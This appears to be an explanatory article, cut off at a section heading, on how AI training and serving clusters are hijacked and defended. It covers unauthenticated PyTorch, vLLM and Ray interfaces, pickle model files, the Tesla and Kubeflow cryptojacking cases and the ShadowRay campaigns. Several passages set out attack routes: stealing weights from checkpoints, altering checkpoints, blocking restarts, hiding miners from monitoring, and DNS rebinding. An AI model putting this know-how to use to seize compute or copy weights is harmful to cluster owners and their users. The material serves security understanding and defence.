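# Takeover of AI computing platforms: how training and serving clusters are hijacked and defended

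## What an AI cluster is made of and what it means to take control of it

An AI cluster is a large group of computers with AI chips, joined by a fast network and used as one machine. Developers use clusters to train models and to serve them. During training, the chips spend weeks adjusting billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Serving means running the finished model to answer its users. A platform takeover happens when someone gains the power to run or change jobs on a cluster without the owner's consent. The intruder may use that power to steal computing time, or to copy the weights, since anyone who has them can run the model. The intruder may also alter the model or the service while people continue to rely on it.

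### The layers

Few operators publish details of their clusters. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the cluster-management software company Lablup, describes one that trained Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters, or weights, in late 2025. The cluster has 63 computers, called nodes, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, for a total of 504. These chips are GPUs, graphics processors that suit the arithmetic of neural networks. A driver in each node's operating system passes work to the chips and reports their faults. Each chip has 192 GB of its own memory, which holds the weights during training.

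The machine room has three networks. InfiniBand, a very fast type of link, carries traffic between chips in different nodes. A second network connects to the storage system, and an Ethernet network carries management traffic. Lablup keeps the three physically separate so that they don't slow each other down, and any security benefit is incidental. All the nodes share about two petabytes of storage, which holds the datasets and the checkpoints, or saved snapshots of a model in training.

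*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 Nvidia H100 chips with much the same structure. Users connect to front-end nodes over a VPN, an encrypted connection, and submit their work from there. A single project had this cluster to itself, but cloud providers more often rent one platform to several customers (tenants) at once.

The orchestrator decides which job runs on which machine. SAKURAONE uses Slurm, which comes from scientific computing, while many other clusters use Kubernetes, which comes from web services. According to the Kubernetes documentation page *Cluster Architecture*, an API server receives commands, a database stores the state of the whole cluster, and a scheduler picks a node for each new job. An agent on every node starts the jobs assigned to it and keeps them running. The API server, database and scheduler belong to the control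 plane, which is the set of services and credentials through which people command a cluster. An intruder who captures one job controls that job and whatever it can reach, while one who captures the control plane controls every job on the cluster.

Jobs usually run in containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. Each container is meant to be isolated from other programs, but it shares the host's operating-system kernel. Sharing the kernel lets containers start quickly, but it is also their weak point, because a flaw in the kernel or the chip driver can expose every container on the node.

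Accounts and keys control access to all of this, and operators tend to put convenience ahead of security. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on an open model trained on 512 Nvidia chips, notes that the cluster's shared storage "enables keyless SSH across the fleet". SSH is the standard tool for logging in to another machine, and this setup lets a user on one node log in to another without presenting a separate key. Insiders can also come from several organisations. Five run the Lablup cluster together: a telecoms company, the model's developer, Lablup, Nvidia and the storage vendor.

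### A training job, from submission to checkpoint

A researcher logs in through a front-end node. The owner trusts this researcher to use the cluster, but the node checks only a password or key, so a thief who has it can log in too.

Next the researcher submits a job, which consists of a container, some training code and a request for chips. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that anyone who may create jobs in a namespace, a named compartment of the cluster, implicitly gets access to the passwords and storage volumes that jobs there can use. The job can also act under any of the namespace's service accounts, which are identities meant for programs. So a researcher with no right to read a certain password can submit a job that receives it. This is privilege escalation, turning limited access to a system into wider or administrator access, and here it needs no software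 bug. "Privileged" containers, if the operator permits them, offer a shorter route because they can reach the node itself. The document advises treating boundaries inside a namespace as weak.

The scheduler waits until it can assign all 60 nodes that the job needs, because a partial start would leave nodes stuck waiting for each other. The nodes then start the container. Lablup's container held an Nvidia base image with PyTorch (the framework the developers used to write their training code) and many other libraries. The owner now trusts everyone who contributed code to any of this software.

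The processes on the 60 nodes still have to find one another, and PyTorch has a component for this. According to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, the component has no authorisation or encryption, for the sake of speed. It accepts connections from anywhere and executes the work it receives without checks, so anybody who can reach the network can run code of their choosing with the privileges of the user who started the job. This is called remote code execution. PyTorch does not count it as a vulnerability, because the component is meant for internal use and the operator is responsible for keeping outsiders off the internal network. TensorFlow, another widely used framework, attaches the same condition to its own server.

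Each node now reads about 200 GB from the shared storage, which takes about 25 minutes. This is safe only if everyone who can write to the storage is trustworthy. Training then begins, and the nodes combine their results after every step, so the whole job runs only as fast as the slowest node.

In the main phase of the Solar Open run, the job saved a checkpoint about every two hours and 13 minutes. Each node copied its share of the model from chip memory to ordinary memory and then to shared storage, roughly 20 GB per node and 1.3 TB in total. Much of that is bookkeeping data for the training algorithm. The weights alone would take up about 204 GB at two bytes per parameter. Lablup counted 523 checkpoints in 55 days, while storage use grew from 450 to 963 TB. This storage is surely the easiest place to steal the weights from, because it holds many successive versions of the model as files,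 and an account with permission to read the directory can copy one without access to the chips.

### A user's request to a served model

To serve a model, software such as vLLM, a popular open-source program, loads the weights from the same files onto the chips and opens a port, a numbered network entrance, to receive users' prompts. If the model is too large for one node, several nodes compute the answer together, passing intermediate results among themselves.

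The operator trusts the user only to send input through one port. The user has to trust the operator more, because the prompt is readable on the machines that process it unless the operator uses confidential computing, hardware that hides data in use even from the operator. There is hardly any checking between nodes. vLLM's *Security* page calls all traffic between nodes "insecure by default" and tells operators to put the nodes on an isolated network, with only the request port open to the outside.

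Even that one port can expose more than the operator intended. A prompt may include a link to a picture for the server to fetch. Unless the operator restricts which sites the server can fetch from, a user can point the link at an internal address that only the server can reach.

The isolated network is also hard to achieve in practice. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202* entry describes a flaw in vLLM's multi-node mode that left an internal channel open on every network connection the machine had, so anyone with access to any of those networks could listen in on users' queries. *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in OSV's open database of software flaws, describes a worse case. One of vLLM's internal services would run code hidden in the data it received. Operators could set a private address for the service, but PyTorch listened on all addresses by default regardless, so the service could still have been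 exposed.

### Four aims, one foothold

An attacker may want free computing time, the weights or the data, a changed model, or an outage. Security specialists usually classify such harms as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, classifies eleven kinds of impact this way and singles out "system compromise" because it can lead to all three kinds of harm. The guide assumes that ordinary network defences already work, so it describes system compromise through malicious prompts and model files, but an attacker can also compromise a system with a stolen password.

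Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, written at Sandia National Laboratories, argue that AI changes what attackers are after. Attackers once sought higher privileges and a path through the network, but they can now aim to corrupt a model's outputs or slow it down. That seems half right, because higher privileges and lateral movement were always means to other ends, and AI adds to the things attackers can do once they have access. Lateral movement is the use of one compromised machine or credential to reach others, and keyless logins make it very easy.

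Suppose an attacker has stolen one researcher's login on a cluster like Lablup's, which lets them submit jobs and read and write the project's storage. We can roughly estimate from the published figures what each aim would require.

Computing time is the simplest thing to steal, since the attacker only has to submit a job. Stealing it from a job that is already running would slow the node down, but nodes also slow down for other reasons, so operators might mistake careful theft for a failing chip. Lablup's operators had no measure of speed per training step and recognised slow nodes only when they compared one session with another.

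An attacker can copy the weights by reading a checkpoint. Moving 200 GB or more out of the building unnoticed is harder, and much of the thinking about protecting weights, including the security levels drawn up by the research organisation RAND, deals with this second step.

To change the model, the attacker could alter a checkpoint and wait for the job to load it again. The wait would be short, because Lablup estimates that the run failed once every 56 hours of training, and each restart began from a saved checkpoint. The best protection at this step is probably how much skill it takes to alter the weights without breaking the model or being noticed.

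Causing an outage takes hardly any skill. The job needed 60 of the 63 nodes simultaneously, so four small jobs on four separate nodes would leave only 59 free and keep it from restarting. Something similar happened by accident when nobody renewed the GPU licences after a hardware replacement. The affected nodes could not rejoin the pool, and the automatic restarts failed for hours.

### Why clusters are hard to defend

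An AI cluster exists to run unfamiliar programs, so their presence isn't the warning sign it would be on most company servers. PyTorch's maintainers face this problem on their test machines, where tests run outsiders' proposed code changes on scarce GPUs. They call this hardware "a lucrative target for resource misuse", and a maintainer must approve each test run a newcomer requests.

Submitted code may also be written by a model. In reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, the model writes programs and the cluster runs them to see whether they work. During its coding tasks, *INTELLECT-3* ran such code in more than 4,000 sandboxes (isolated containers) at once, and the design aimed for 256 on a single node. Each sandbox had an extra software layer between the program and the host's kernel. *Thomson* (2026), a report on another family of models, describes a similar precaution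 in which each session can access its task files and approved tools, but no credentials or host data.

The *INTELLECT-3* team first sent every command through Kubernetes' control plane, which authenticates and logs each request. With thousands of sandboxes, a command took up to 2.5 seconds, so the team built a gateway that sends commands to the sandboxes directly. The sandboxes are still isolated, but these commands skip the control plane's checks and log. PyTorch's developers made the same trade-off when they left out authorisation. Every check costs money on a machine this expensive, and checks between components inside the cluster are the first to be dropped.

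The software also changes fast, and some clusters run much older versions than others. Lablup's cluster trained on a development build of PyTorch dated 30 August 2025, and code only a few days old has had little scrutiny. Its chips were so new that other parts of the software did not yet support them properly. SAKURAONE ran Slurm 22.05.9, from a release line that began in May 2022, and software that old tends to have known flaws. Patching takes time away from training. Lablup's cluster was running 60-node jobs 96.6% of the time, and a restart required about half an hour of loading.

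Another difficulty is that a file of weights can be a program. PyTorch's policy states, "Pytorch models are programs". Some formats, of which Safetensors is the best known, store only numbers and labels. But Pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding the object, and opening the file runs them. These instructions can call other functions on the machine, including ones that start programs, so an attacker can put a command in a model file that runs when a researcher loads the model. Datasets can carry the same risk, because NumPy files, a common format for arrays of data, can also contain Pickle.

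The obvious remedy is to stop using Pickle, and most people have. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. It found that 929 of them (9.3%) still contained Pickle files, including files from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. The most popular one had 7.2 million downloads a month.

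PyTorch offers a restricted loader for such files, which permits only a list of approved operations. The policy that came with version 2.6 described it as secure "to our knowledge". The same version fixed a flaw in the loader, rated 9.3 out of 10, that allowed a model file to execute code remotely despite the restriction, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025). Nine months later, OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) described another crafted checkpoint that could corrupt the loader's memory and possibly run code. Restricted loading also blocks some safe files. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which PickleBall, a stricter loader from other researchers, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models.

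Scanners, which inspect a file before anyone opens it, can flag harmless models as dangerous. Most look for the names of dangerous functions, some of which harmless models also use. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in tests by Qin and colleagues. People who see a false alarm on every fourth file will presumably learn to ignore the warnings. Attackers can also build a file so that the dangerous name never appears in it. Qin and colleagues' own scanner traces what a file's instructions would do without running them. It caught all 92 malicious files in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The researchers already knew about those 92 attacks and had invented some of them, so the result is weak evidence that the scanner would catch new ones.

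A file format that holds no instructions removes most of this danger, but the program that reads the file can still use its contents unsafely. In an example from TensorFlow's policy, a program builds a file name from text in a checkpoint, so whoever wrote the checkpoint decides which file the program opens.

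## Exposed control consoles and stolen computing time, 2018 to 2022

In the first widely reported takeovers of container clusters, attackers stole computing time to mine cryptocurrency, a kind of theft that security researchers call cryptojacking. In mining, computers compete to solve a puzzle by making enormous numbers of guesses, and the winner receives new coins. Cryptojacking raises the victim's electricity bill and makes the machine much slower, according to *SoK* (2021), a survey of the malware involved. Some early mining programs ran in web pages and used visitors' PCs. Others ran on servers, and the survey mentions the arrest of several scientists who had installed them at the facility where they worked.

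In October 2017 RedLock, a cloud-security startup, reported finding Kubernetes consoles with no password. A console is a web page where administrators see what is running on a cluster and start new containers. Many of these consoles leaked the keys to their owners' cloud accounts, and some of the clusters were already mining Bitcoin without their owners' knowledge.

### Tesla's open console

*Tesla Hackers Hijacked Amazon Cloud Account to Mine Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2018) reports that in January 2018 RedLock's researchers found credentials for an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account in a Kubernetes console that anyone on the internet could open without a password. They traced the account to Tesla. "We weren't the first to get to it," said Varun Badhwar, RedLock's chief executive. Someone was already using the account to mine cryptocurrency.

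An open console is dangerous because it gives access to the control plane, which can read every password and key the cluster stores and control its jobs, according to *11 Ways (Not) to Get Hacked* (2018), a post on the Kubernetes blog. Tesla's console gave intruders at least enough control to run mining scripts. It also let them look inside a pod, the unit of one or more containers that Kubernetes schedules together, where they found AWS credentials. With those credentials, they could move from the cluster to the cloud account without a second break-in and open a storage area that held telemetry, mapping and vehicle-servicing data.

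It is unclear whether the thieves took any data. RedLock said the thieves had gained access to non-public Tesla data, and Hackett wrote that the breach had exposed proprietary data, but neither reported that anyone had copied it. Badhwar said the data contained no personal information "per se", but that his team had not looked very far. Tesla said the impact seemed limited to test cars used by its own engineers, and that it had found no sign of harm to customers' privacy or vehicle safety.

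The thieves took some care to stay hidden. Most miners join a pool, a service that divides the guessing among many machines and shares out the coins, and defenders can spot them by watching for connections to well-known pools. Tesla's intruders instead installed their own pool software and connected to an unlisted address. They hid the server's real location behind Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many ordinary websites. RedLock also found that the software used a non-standard port, according to PortSwigger's *Hackers infiltrated electric car giant’s cloud environment*. The thieves also seem to have kept the processor load low, giving up some income to avoid notice.

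RedLock could not tell which coin the attackers had mined, how much of it, or for how long. Tesla fixed the problem in about two business days and paid the researchers a $3,133.70 reward. RedLock had found similar mining at the insurer Aviva and the digital-security company Gemalto.

In February 2018 RedLock estimated that 8% of organisations had suffered cryptojacking in the cloud. Its next quarterly figure was 25%, according to Tripwire's *Cryptojacking affected a quarter of organizations in the cloud, finds report*. RedLock sold cloud monitoring, so it had an interest in high numbers, but a rise this steep probably reflects some real growth.

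### Kubeflow, where the dashboard could run containers

None of these accounts describes AI work on Tesla's cluster. The same mistake also occurred with Kubeflow, an open-source toolkit for running machine-learning jobs on Kubernetes. In April 2020 Microsoft's security team noticed the same suspicious container image, the packaged file from which a container starts, on many of its customers' clusters. The image contained a miner. Most of the affected clusters ran Kubeflow, which suggested that the attackers had got in through it. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) reported that the attack affected tens of clusters and was the first Microsoft had seen on Kubeflow specifically.

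Kubeflow's default setting was safe. Researchers work through a web dashboard, and the gateway in front of it accepts connections only from inside the cluster, so anyone outside has to tunnel through the Kubernetes API server. Some users switched the gateway to a type with a public internet address. Microsoft believes they did so for the convenience of opening the dashboard directly, but the change let anyone on the internet open it too. Kubeflow treated a stranger as a new user and prompted them to create a namespace, with "anonymous" as the suggested name. Microsoft saw that name on many of the attacked clusters and took it as a clue to how the thieves had got in.

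The dashboard is designed to start containers, so an intruder didn't need a software flaw. Microsoft demonstrated two ways to misuse it. Kubeflow lets users start a notebook server, which provides a web page for writing and running code, and choose its container image. Kubeflow doesn't check that the image contains a notebook, so an attacker can supply one that contains a cryptocurrency miner instead. An attacker can also run code in a genuine notebook. By default, the service account in the notebook's container is allowed to start more containers in its namespace, and the attacker's code can use that account.

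A second campaign began in late May 2021. Weizman (2021), in *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow*, described a burst of containers that appeared on many clusters at the same moment. He inferred that the attackers had scanned for open dashboards in advance and kept a list. This time they used Kubeflow's pipelines, which run a series of steps, each in its own container. One container checked what processors and GPUs the cluster had. At least two more did the mining, including one on ordinary processors and one on GPUs.

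The images were genuine copies of TensorFlow from its official account. Many machine-learning clusters run TensorFlow, so an administrator checking a list of images would have seen nothing unusual. The official image also included the software needed to use the GPUs. Only the command that each container ran at startup revealed the mining. A year earlier, Microsoft had advised operators to allow only trusted images, but a list that included TensorFlow would not have blocked this attack.

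### Why mining pays on a stolen machine

A miner's expected income depends on its share of all the guessing on the network. When a coin's price rises, more people mine it, and each machine's share shrinks. Anyone who rents a cloud machine at the normal price to mine will usually lose money. A thief pays neither the rent nor the electricity, so almost any income is profit.

In early 2022, Amazon charged $3.06 an hour for a machine with one Nvidia V100, a common data-centre GPU of the period, which could earn about $5.92 a day mining Ethereum, before any pool fees. Holori's *AWS p3.2xlarge Price* still listed that hourly price in 2026, and it matches the launch price of $24.48 an hour for eight chips in TOP500's *Amazon Is First Cloud Provider to Launch V100 GPU Instances*. The earnings figure is the chip's share of Ethereum's daily payout, in proportion to its mining speed. In 2021 a GitHub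 user, mludvig, measured that speed on Amazon's machines at 93 million guesses a second. The whole network made about a million billion guesses a second, by the early-2022 figures in Tom's Hardware's *How to Mine Ethereum* (2021). It paid out about 6,500 rewards a day, each of about 3.5 coins at $2,800 a coin, or $63.7 million in total.

| Who pays for the chip | Cost per day | Mining income per day | Cost per dollar mined |
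|---|---|---|---|
| Customer at Amazon's normal price ($3.06 an hour) | $73.44 | $5.92 | $12.40 |
| Customer at the discounted price for spare machines ($0.92 an hour) | $22.08 | $5.92 | $3.73 |
| Owner, counting only electricity (300 watts at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour) | $0.72 | $5.92 | $0.12 |
| Thief | $0 | $5.92 | $0 |

Renting a machine to mine cryptocurrency lost money, even at the discounted price. Owners who had already paid for their chips could make a profit, but a new card might take most of a year to pay for itself, and mining on Ethereum was about to end. A thief who held an eight-chip machine for 30 days would have made about $1,420 and left the victim with a bill of about $17,600. Victims who owned their machines would have lost less money, but they would also have lost the work the chips could have done in that time.

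The result depends heavily on coin prices. From August 2018 to July 2020, a period that includes the first Kubeflow campaign, a chip of about this speed earned less than $2 a day, so each dollar mined would have cost a victim who rented the chip nearly $40. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022. In May 2026 a V100 mining other coins earned $0.56 a day and used $0.72 of electricity, according to the *Nvidia V100 SXM* page of MiningBoard's mining calculator. At those rates even the chip's owner loses money by mining. A thief, who doesn't pay for the electricity, still gains a little, but some thieves have switched to running AI models on stolen machines.

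Lang (2022), in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, traced about 40 coins of Monero, worth some $8,100, to TeamTNT, a group that had attacked cloud servers since late 2019 and may have been a single person. Lang's colleagues at the security company Sysdig then mined Monero on rented Amazon machines and found that one coin cost about $11,000 to mine. They estimated the victims' total bill at $430,000, or $53 for every dollar the thief made. Sysdig based this estimate on Amazon's prices because it didn't have the victims' invoices. The estimate covers only the wallets (accounts holding the coins) that Sysdig found, so the real damage was probably larger.

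TeamTNT's ratio is about four times as bad as the V100's, probably mainly because of the hardware. Lang explained that most cloud machines have no GPU, so thieves usually mined Monero, which ordinary processors can handle. GPU clusters earned thieves more for the same rental value, which is why Microsoft called machine-learning clusters "a perfect target".

Thieves care about their own income and effort, not the waste they impose on victims. TeamTNT kept the effort low by automating its attacks and allegedly captured more than 10,000 devices in one campaign. Mining also attracts less police attention than ransomware, where an attack on a hospital can set off a manhunt. Gaurav Kumar, RedLock's chief technology officer, argued that rising coin prices had made computing power far more lucrative to steal than data, according to FindLaw's *Hackers Cryptojack Tesla Cloud*.

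### What defenders concluded

Defenders largely agreed that operators should keep consoles off the public internet, require a login, give each account only the permissions it needs (least privilege), and set up alerts for unusual load. A private console or a working login would have kept the thieves out of both Tesla's cluster and the Kubeflow dashboards.

Getting people to use these protections was the harder problem. NSA and CISA's *Kubernetes Hardening Guide* (2022), from two US government security agencies, recommended that administrators turn off anonymous login, which Kubernetes allows by default, and turn on audit logs, which it leaves off. Kubeflow's default, by contrast, was secure but awkward, so users undid it. Weizman's advice seems the most realistic. He accepted that some teams would put the dashboard on the internet and told them to make visitors sign in, for example with their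 company accounts. Ray, another orchestrator, was later the subject of a long dispute over who should provide that login.

Least privilege limits the damage an intruder can do. Tesla's AWS credentials should not have been readable from the console. Many cloud machines can also fetch temporary credentials from an internal address called the metadata service, and the Kubernetes post advised operators to test that containers can't reach it. By 2022 TeamTNT's scripts were connecting to that service, and Lang suspected that the group wanted the credentials to start more machines. Least privilege protects the rest of the cloud account better than it protects computing time, because researchers need permission to start jobs.

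Alerts for high resource use, which Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (2021) recommended, have a similar weakness. They suit a web server that is idle at night, but GPUs in a training cluster are supposed to run at full load, so a miner there hardly stands out. Alerts can also come too late. Attackers broke into one vulnerable Google machine less than 30 minutes after its owner started it, according to ITPro's *Compromised Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers*. Rosenblatt, Google Cloud's security editor, and a colleague wrote that mining software was sometimes on a machine within 22 seconds of a break-in. Google therefore had good reason to stress basic precautions. Of the compromised machines it examined, 48% had weak or missing passwords or an interface that required no login, according to Neowin's *Google Cloud instances are being hacked to mine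 crypto*.

### The models nobody seemed to want

Of 50 recently compromised machines that Google examined in 2021, 86% were mining cryptocurrency. Data theft did not appear to be the aim, and Google's analysts concluded that the attackers were scanning for any open machine rather than targeting particular customers. Jen Burns, an engineer at MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, likewise said that most hostile activity in containers led to mining, according to LIFARS's *MITRE ATT&CK v9 is out and includes ATT&CK for Containers* (2021). The NSA still named data theft as the traditional main motive for attacking Kubernetes. Stealing a model would count as data theft, but defenders had not yet identified models as needing separate protection.

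Microsoft's two reports on Kubeflow warn about the GPUs but do not mention that someone might copy or alter a model, although the clusters were built to train models. The thieves may well have been able to access models, because an account that can start containers in a namespace can usually mount the storage there too.

The evidence was also bound to overrepresent mining, because a miner runs up a bill, connects to a pool and collects coins in a wallet that researchers can trace. Someone who copied a model file and left would have produced none of these signs. Lang wrote in 2022 that espionage might be taking place in the cloud unnoticed.

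## The dispute over Ray's missing authentication, 2023 to 2026

Ray is an open-source orchestrator for Python programs. A developer can write a program on a laptop and run it on thousands of nodes with few changes. AI teams use Ray to prepare data, train models and serve them. The company Anyscale maintains Ray and counts Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among its users, according to The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say*. In October 2025, Ray joined PyTorch and vLLM at the PyTorch Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray to Deliver a Unified Open Source AI Compute* (2025).

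The programmer marks the parts of a program that can run separately, and Ray sends each part to a node with free processors or GPUs. A head node coordinates the others and runs a web dashboard and an interface that accepts new jobs. A job is a command, usually with files attached. Ray cannot distinguish a training script from a cryptocurrency miner, so the interface runs whatever it receives. For years it required no login, so anyone who could reach the head node over the network could run code on the cluster.

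### A critical flaw or a design choice

The security company Bishop Fox privately reported the missing login to Anyscale on 28 August 2023. Bishop Fox (2023) rated it critical because a stranger could submit and delete jobs, read stored data and gain access to the operating system of every node. On Amazon's cloud, Ray's nodes by default held credentials with full permissions over virtual machines and storage, which an intruder could try to take and use outside the cluster. Ray had an optional mode in which machines proved their identity with certificates, but it had no levels of permission, so an administrator could not let a colleague look at the dashboard without also letting them run code.

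At about the same time, another researcher, Bryce Bearchell, reported the problem twice through a platform run by the company Protect AI. The platform closed both reports because Anyscale considered the behaviour intentional. The flaw still entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

In November 2023, Anyscale responded in *Update on Ray CVEs* that Ray exists to provide "arbitrary remote code execution (RCE) as-a-service", so the ability to run code remotely was not a flaw. The company placed Ray's security boundary at the edge of the cluster. Operators had to keep untrusted machines off the network, and everyone inside was entitled to run code. Anyscale had fixed four other reported problems but called them bugs rather than vulnerabilities, because anyone able to exploit one could have run code by submitting a job.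 PyTorch's maintainers defend their own unprotected internal component in much the same way.

Anyscale also thought a login might do harm, because users might trust it too much and neglect the network around the cluster, leaving them with "the facade of security". The company admitted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication as an extra layer in a later release. According to the Israeli company Oligo Security, Anyscale considered adding authentication complicated and likely to break existing set-ups.

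Bishop Fox gave users nearly the same advice as Anyscale: run Ray on an isolated network, with a separate login in front of the dashboard if people needed to open it from elsewhere. The two sides disagreed over what Ray should do when users ignored that advice. Anyscale's position was weaker because, as Oligo found, Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged users to make the dashboard listen on all of a machine's network addresses. This exposes the dashboard to the internet only if the surrounding network lets the traffic in, but on a cloud machine with a public address, one careless firewall rule is enough to do that.

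The dispute made the problem harder to notice. The catalogue marked the entry "disputed", and many of the scanners that companies use to find vulnerable software skip such entries. Google's OSV database did not list the problem at first. Users who did hear of it had no fixed version to install.

### ShadowRay

In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had taken over thousands of Ray servers that were open to the internet. It named the flaw ShadowRay. The earliest trace of the attacks was a remote-control connection opened from a Ray cluster on 5 September 2023, eight days after Bishop Fox's private report and more than two months before the public disclosure. The attackers could have learned of the flaw from Ray's manual, without the researchers' help.

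Most of the clusters that Oligo reported to their owners already contained miners or remote-control connections. One attacker ranked 148th among the 3,216 miners in a pool. The mining resembled the Kubeflow campaigns of 2020 and 2021, but Oligo looked more closely at what else was on the machines. It found passwords for production databases, keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. It also found tokens for Hugging Face that would have let a thief replace a company's models with altered ones. Some clusters were handling users' queries at the time, and an intruder could have changed the answers.

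It is less clear how much of this the attackers took. Oligo saw in Ray's job history that attackers had copied files of password hashes, the scrambled form in which a computer stores passwords. For the databases, tokens and models, Oligo mostly showed what an intruder could have reached. Its summary, which The Record repeated, goes further than these examples in saying that "a trove of sensitive information has been leaked".

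Oligo called ShadowRay the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in its catalogue of attacks, repeats the claim and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors. But the Kubeflow attackers had already hijacked machine-learning clusters through an open dashboard. Microsoft blamed that on users' settings, so ShadowRay is the first case only if Ray's missing login counts as a vulnerability, which Anyscale denied.

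### ShadowRay 2.0

A second campaign was under way by November 2025 and may have begun in September 2024. In the Oligo report *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) attributed it to a new group that called itself IronErn440. The attackers got in through the same open job interface.

Once the attackers controlled a head node, they used Ray to list every working node and run a job on each. This is an ordinary use of an orchestrator, so they didn't need to break into the other nodes. To spread between clusters, they used captured machines to scan the internet for other Ray dashboards. They sent each new dashboard a harmless test job that contacted a server they were watching. If the job made contact, they knew the cluster would run their code and sent the full program. They could then use the new cluster to scan for more dashboards. The PCPJack worm also attacks Ray.

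The attackers could also read the error messages from failed jobs in Ray's job history and use them to correct their code. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote much of that code, because the scripts contained long explanatory comments and pointless status messages, and one comment read like the reply to a request. This evidence is suggestive, though people also write needless comments.

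One script counted a cluster's processors and GPUs and used 60% of them for mining. Lumelsky and Elbaz believe the attackers chose this cap to avoid notice, because the owner's jobs could keep running on the rest. However, several clusters showed processor use of 99%. The attackers also gave their miners the names of ordinary system programs. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU use even though 23.9 GB of GPU memory was occupied, apparently because the miner ran as a separate program that Ray did not count.

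Several gangs had found the same clusters and fought over them. The scripts shut down known miners by name, along with any program using more than 25% of a processor, but spared the gang's own. The 25% rule can easily shut down the owner's training job too, and Lumelsky and Elbaz report that attackers often ended legitimate work. The gang also blocked the addresses of rival mining pools and, much as the owner should have done, changed the firewall to keep other attackers out.

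The captured machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from a page on GitLab, a site where programmers share code. GitLab removed the page on 5 November after Oligo reported it. By 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked them a week later, but this did not close the dashboards, and the attackers opened a new account within two hours.

Lumelsky and Elbaz found that, besides stealing computing time, the attackers had copied credentials giving full control of a company's production database. The attackers also used a tool on some machines to flood outside websites with connections. One server had access to a 240 GB compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. The attackers could have copied it, but Lumelsky and Elbaz do not report that they did.

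### Two large numbers

Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that more than 230,000 Ray servers were open to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. The figure came from Shodan, a search engine that records which programs answer on internet addresses. It includes honeypots, which are decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers. Oligo confirmed only "a portion" of the servers as vulnerable or compromised and did not publish how large that portion was. Its comparisons are also inconsistent, since one chart caption describes a tenfold increase, but 230,000 is far more than ten times a few thousand. Ray's use has surely grown, and decoys may account for part of the rise. The number is best read as a count of systems that looked like Ray from outside, not of victims.

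Oligo's 2024 value of "almost a billion USD" is much less reliable. Oligo based it on hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines, and on Amazon's prices for GPU machines, which reached $858,480 a year. It did not publish the number of machines or the price it used for each. At the top price, about 1,165 machines would cost a billion dollars to rent for a year, so hundreds of clusters could reach that total with only a few machines each. But few of the machines can have been that expensive. One that Oligo showed had A6000 chips, workstation cards that cost far less than the chips in Amazon's most expensive machines.

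For a rough check, Lumelsky and Elbaz described a cluster captured in the second campaign, with more than 1,000 nodes and a rental price above $3 million a year, or around $3,000 per node. At that rate, 1,165 machines would cost about $3.5 million a year. The machines in the first campaign may well have been better, so the true figure probably lies between the two estimates, which can differ by a factor of nearly 300 depending on the type of machine assumed. Both measure what a customer would pay to rent the hardware for a year, not the owners' losses or the thieves' income. Mining brings in only a small fraction of the rent.

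Almost all the public evidence on both campaigns comes from Oligo, which sells software for detecting such attacks. The basic finding is still solid because Ray's dashboards openly displayed the attackers' jobs, but the totals are more doubtful.

### A web page inside the trusted network

Anyscale's position depended on operators being able to isolate a cluster and trust everything inside it. CVE-2025-62593, a flaw published in November 2025, showed how hard this is. It let a web page send jobs to Ray running on the visitor's own computer, even if outsiders could not connect to that computer directly.

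Developers often run Ray on a laptop to test their code. Ray's maintainers knew that a web page might try to reach it there, so Ray rejected requests that appeared to come from a browser. It recognised them by a label that browsers attach to each request. But Firefox and Safari let a page's script change that label, as Saglam (2026) explains for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*. The attack didn't work in Chrome, which doesn't allow that change.

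Browsers have a second defence, which stops a page from one site from freely using another. But a browser identifies a site by its name, and the site's owner decides which machine that name points to. In a technique called DNS rebinding, the attacker's page loads normally, and the attacker then points the name at the visitor's own machine. The browser treats that machine as part of the attacker's site and lets the page send requests to it. A developer who opened a malicious page, or just saw a malicious advertisement, could end up running the attacker's code.

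According to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), an attacker could use the same trick to go through the developer's browser to other copies of Ray on a private company network. This could work even if the company had followed Anyscale's instructions and its firewall blocked all incoming connections, because the browser is already behind the firewall and runs code from outside websites. The advisory attributed the flaw to the "longstanding decision" not to require authentication and rated its severity 9.4 out of 10.

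A token, a long secret that each request must include, would have stopped this attack, because the web page could make the browser send a request but could not read or guess the secret. Ray's maintainers replaced the faulty browser check in version 2.52.0. In February 2026, Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Affecting ray package* described how a web page could still delete jobs or shut down services through a reachable dashboard if the operator had not turned on tokens. Version 2.54.0 fixed that flaw.

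### From optional tokens to a default

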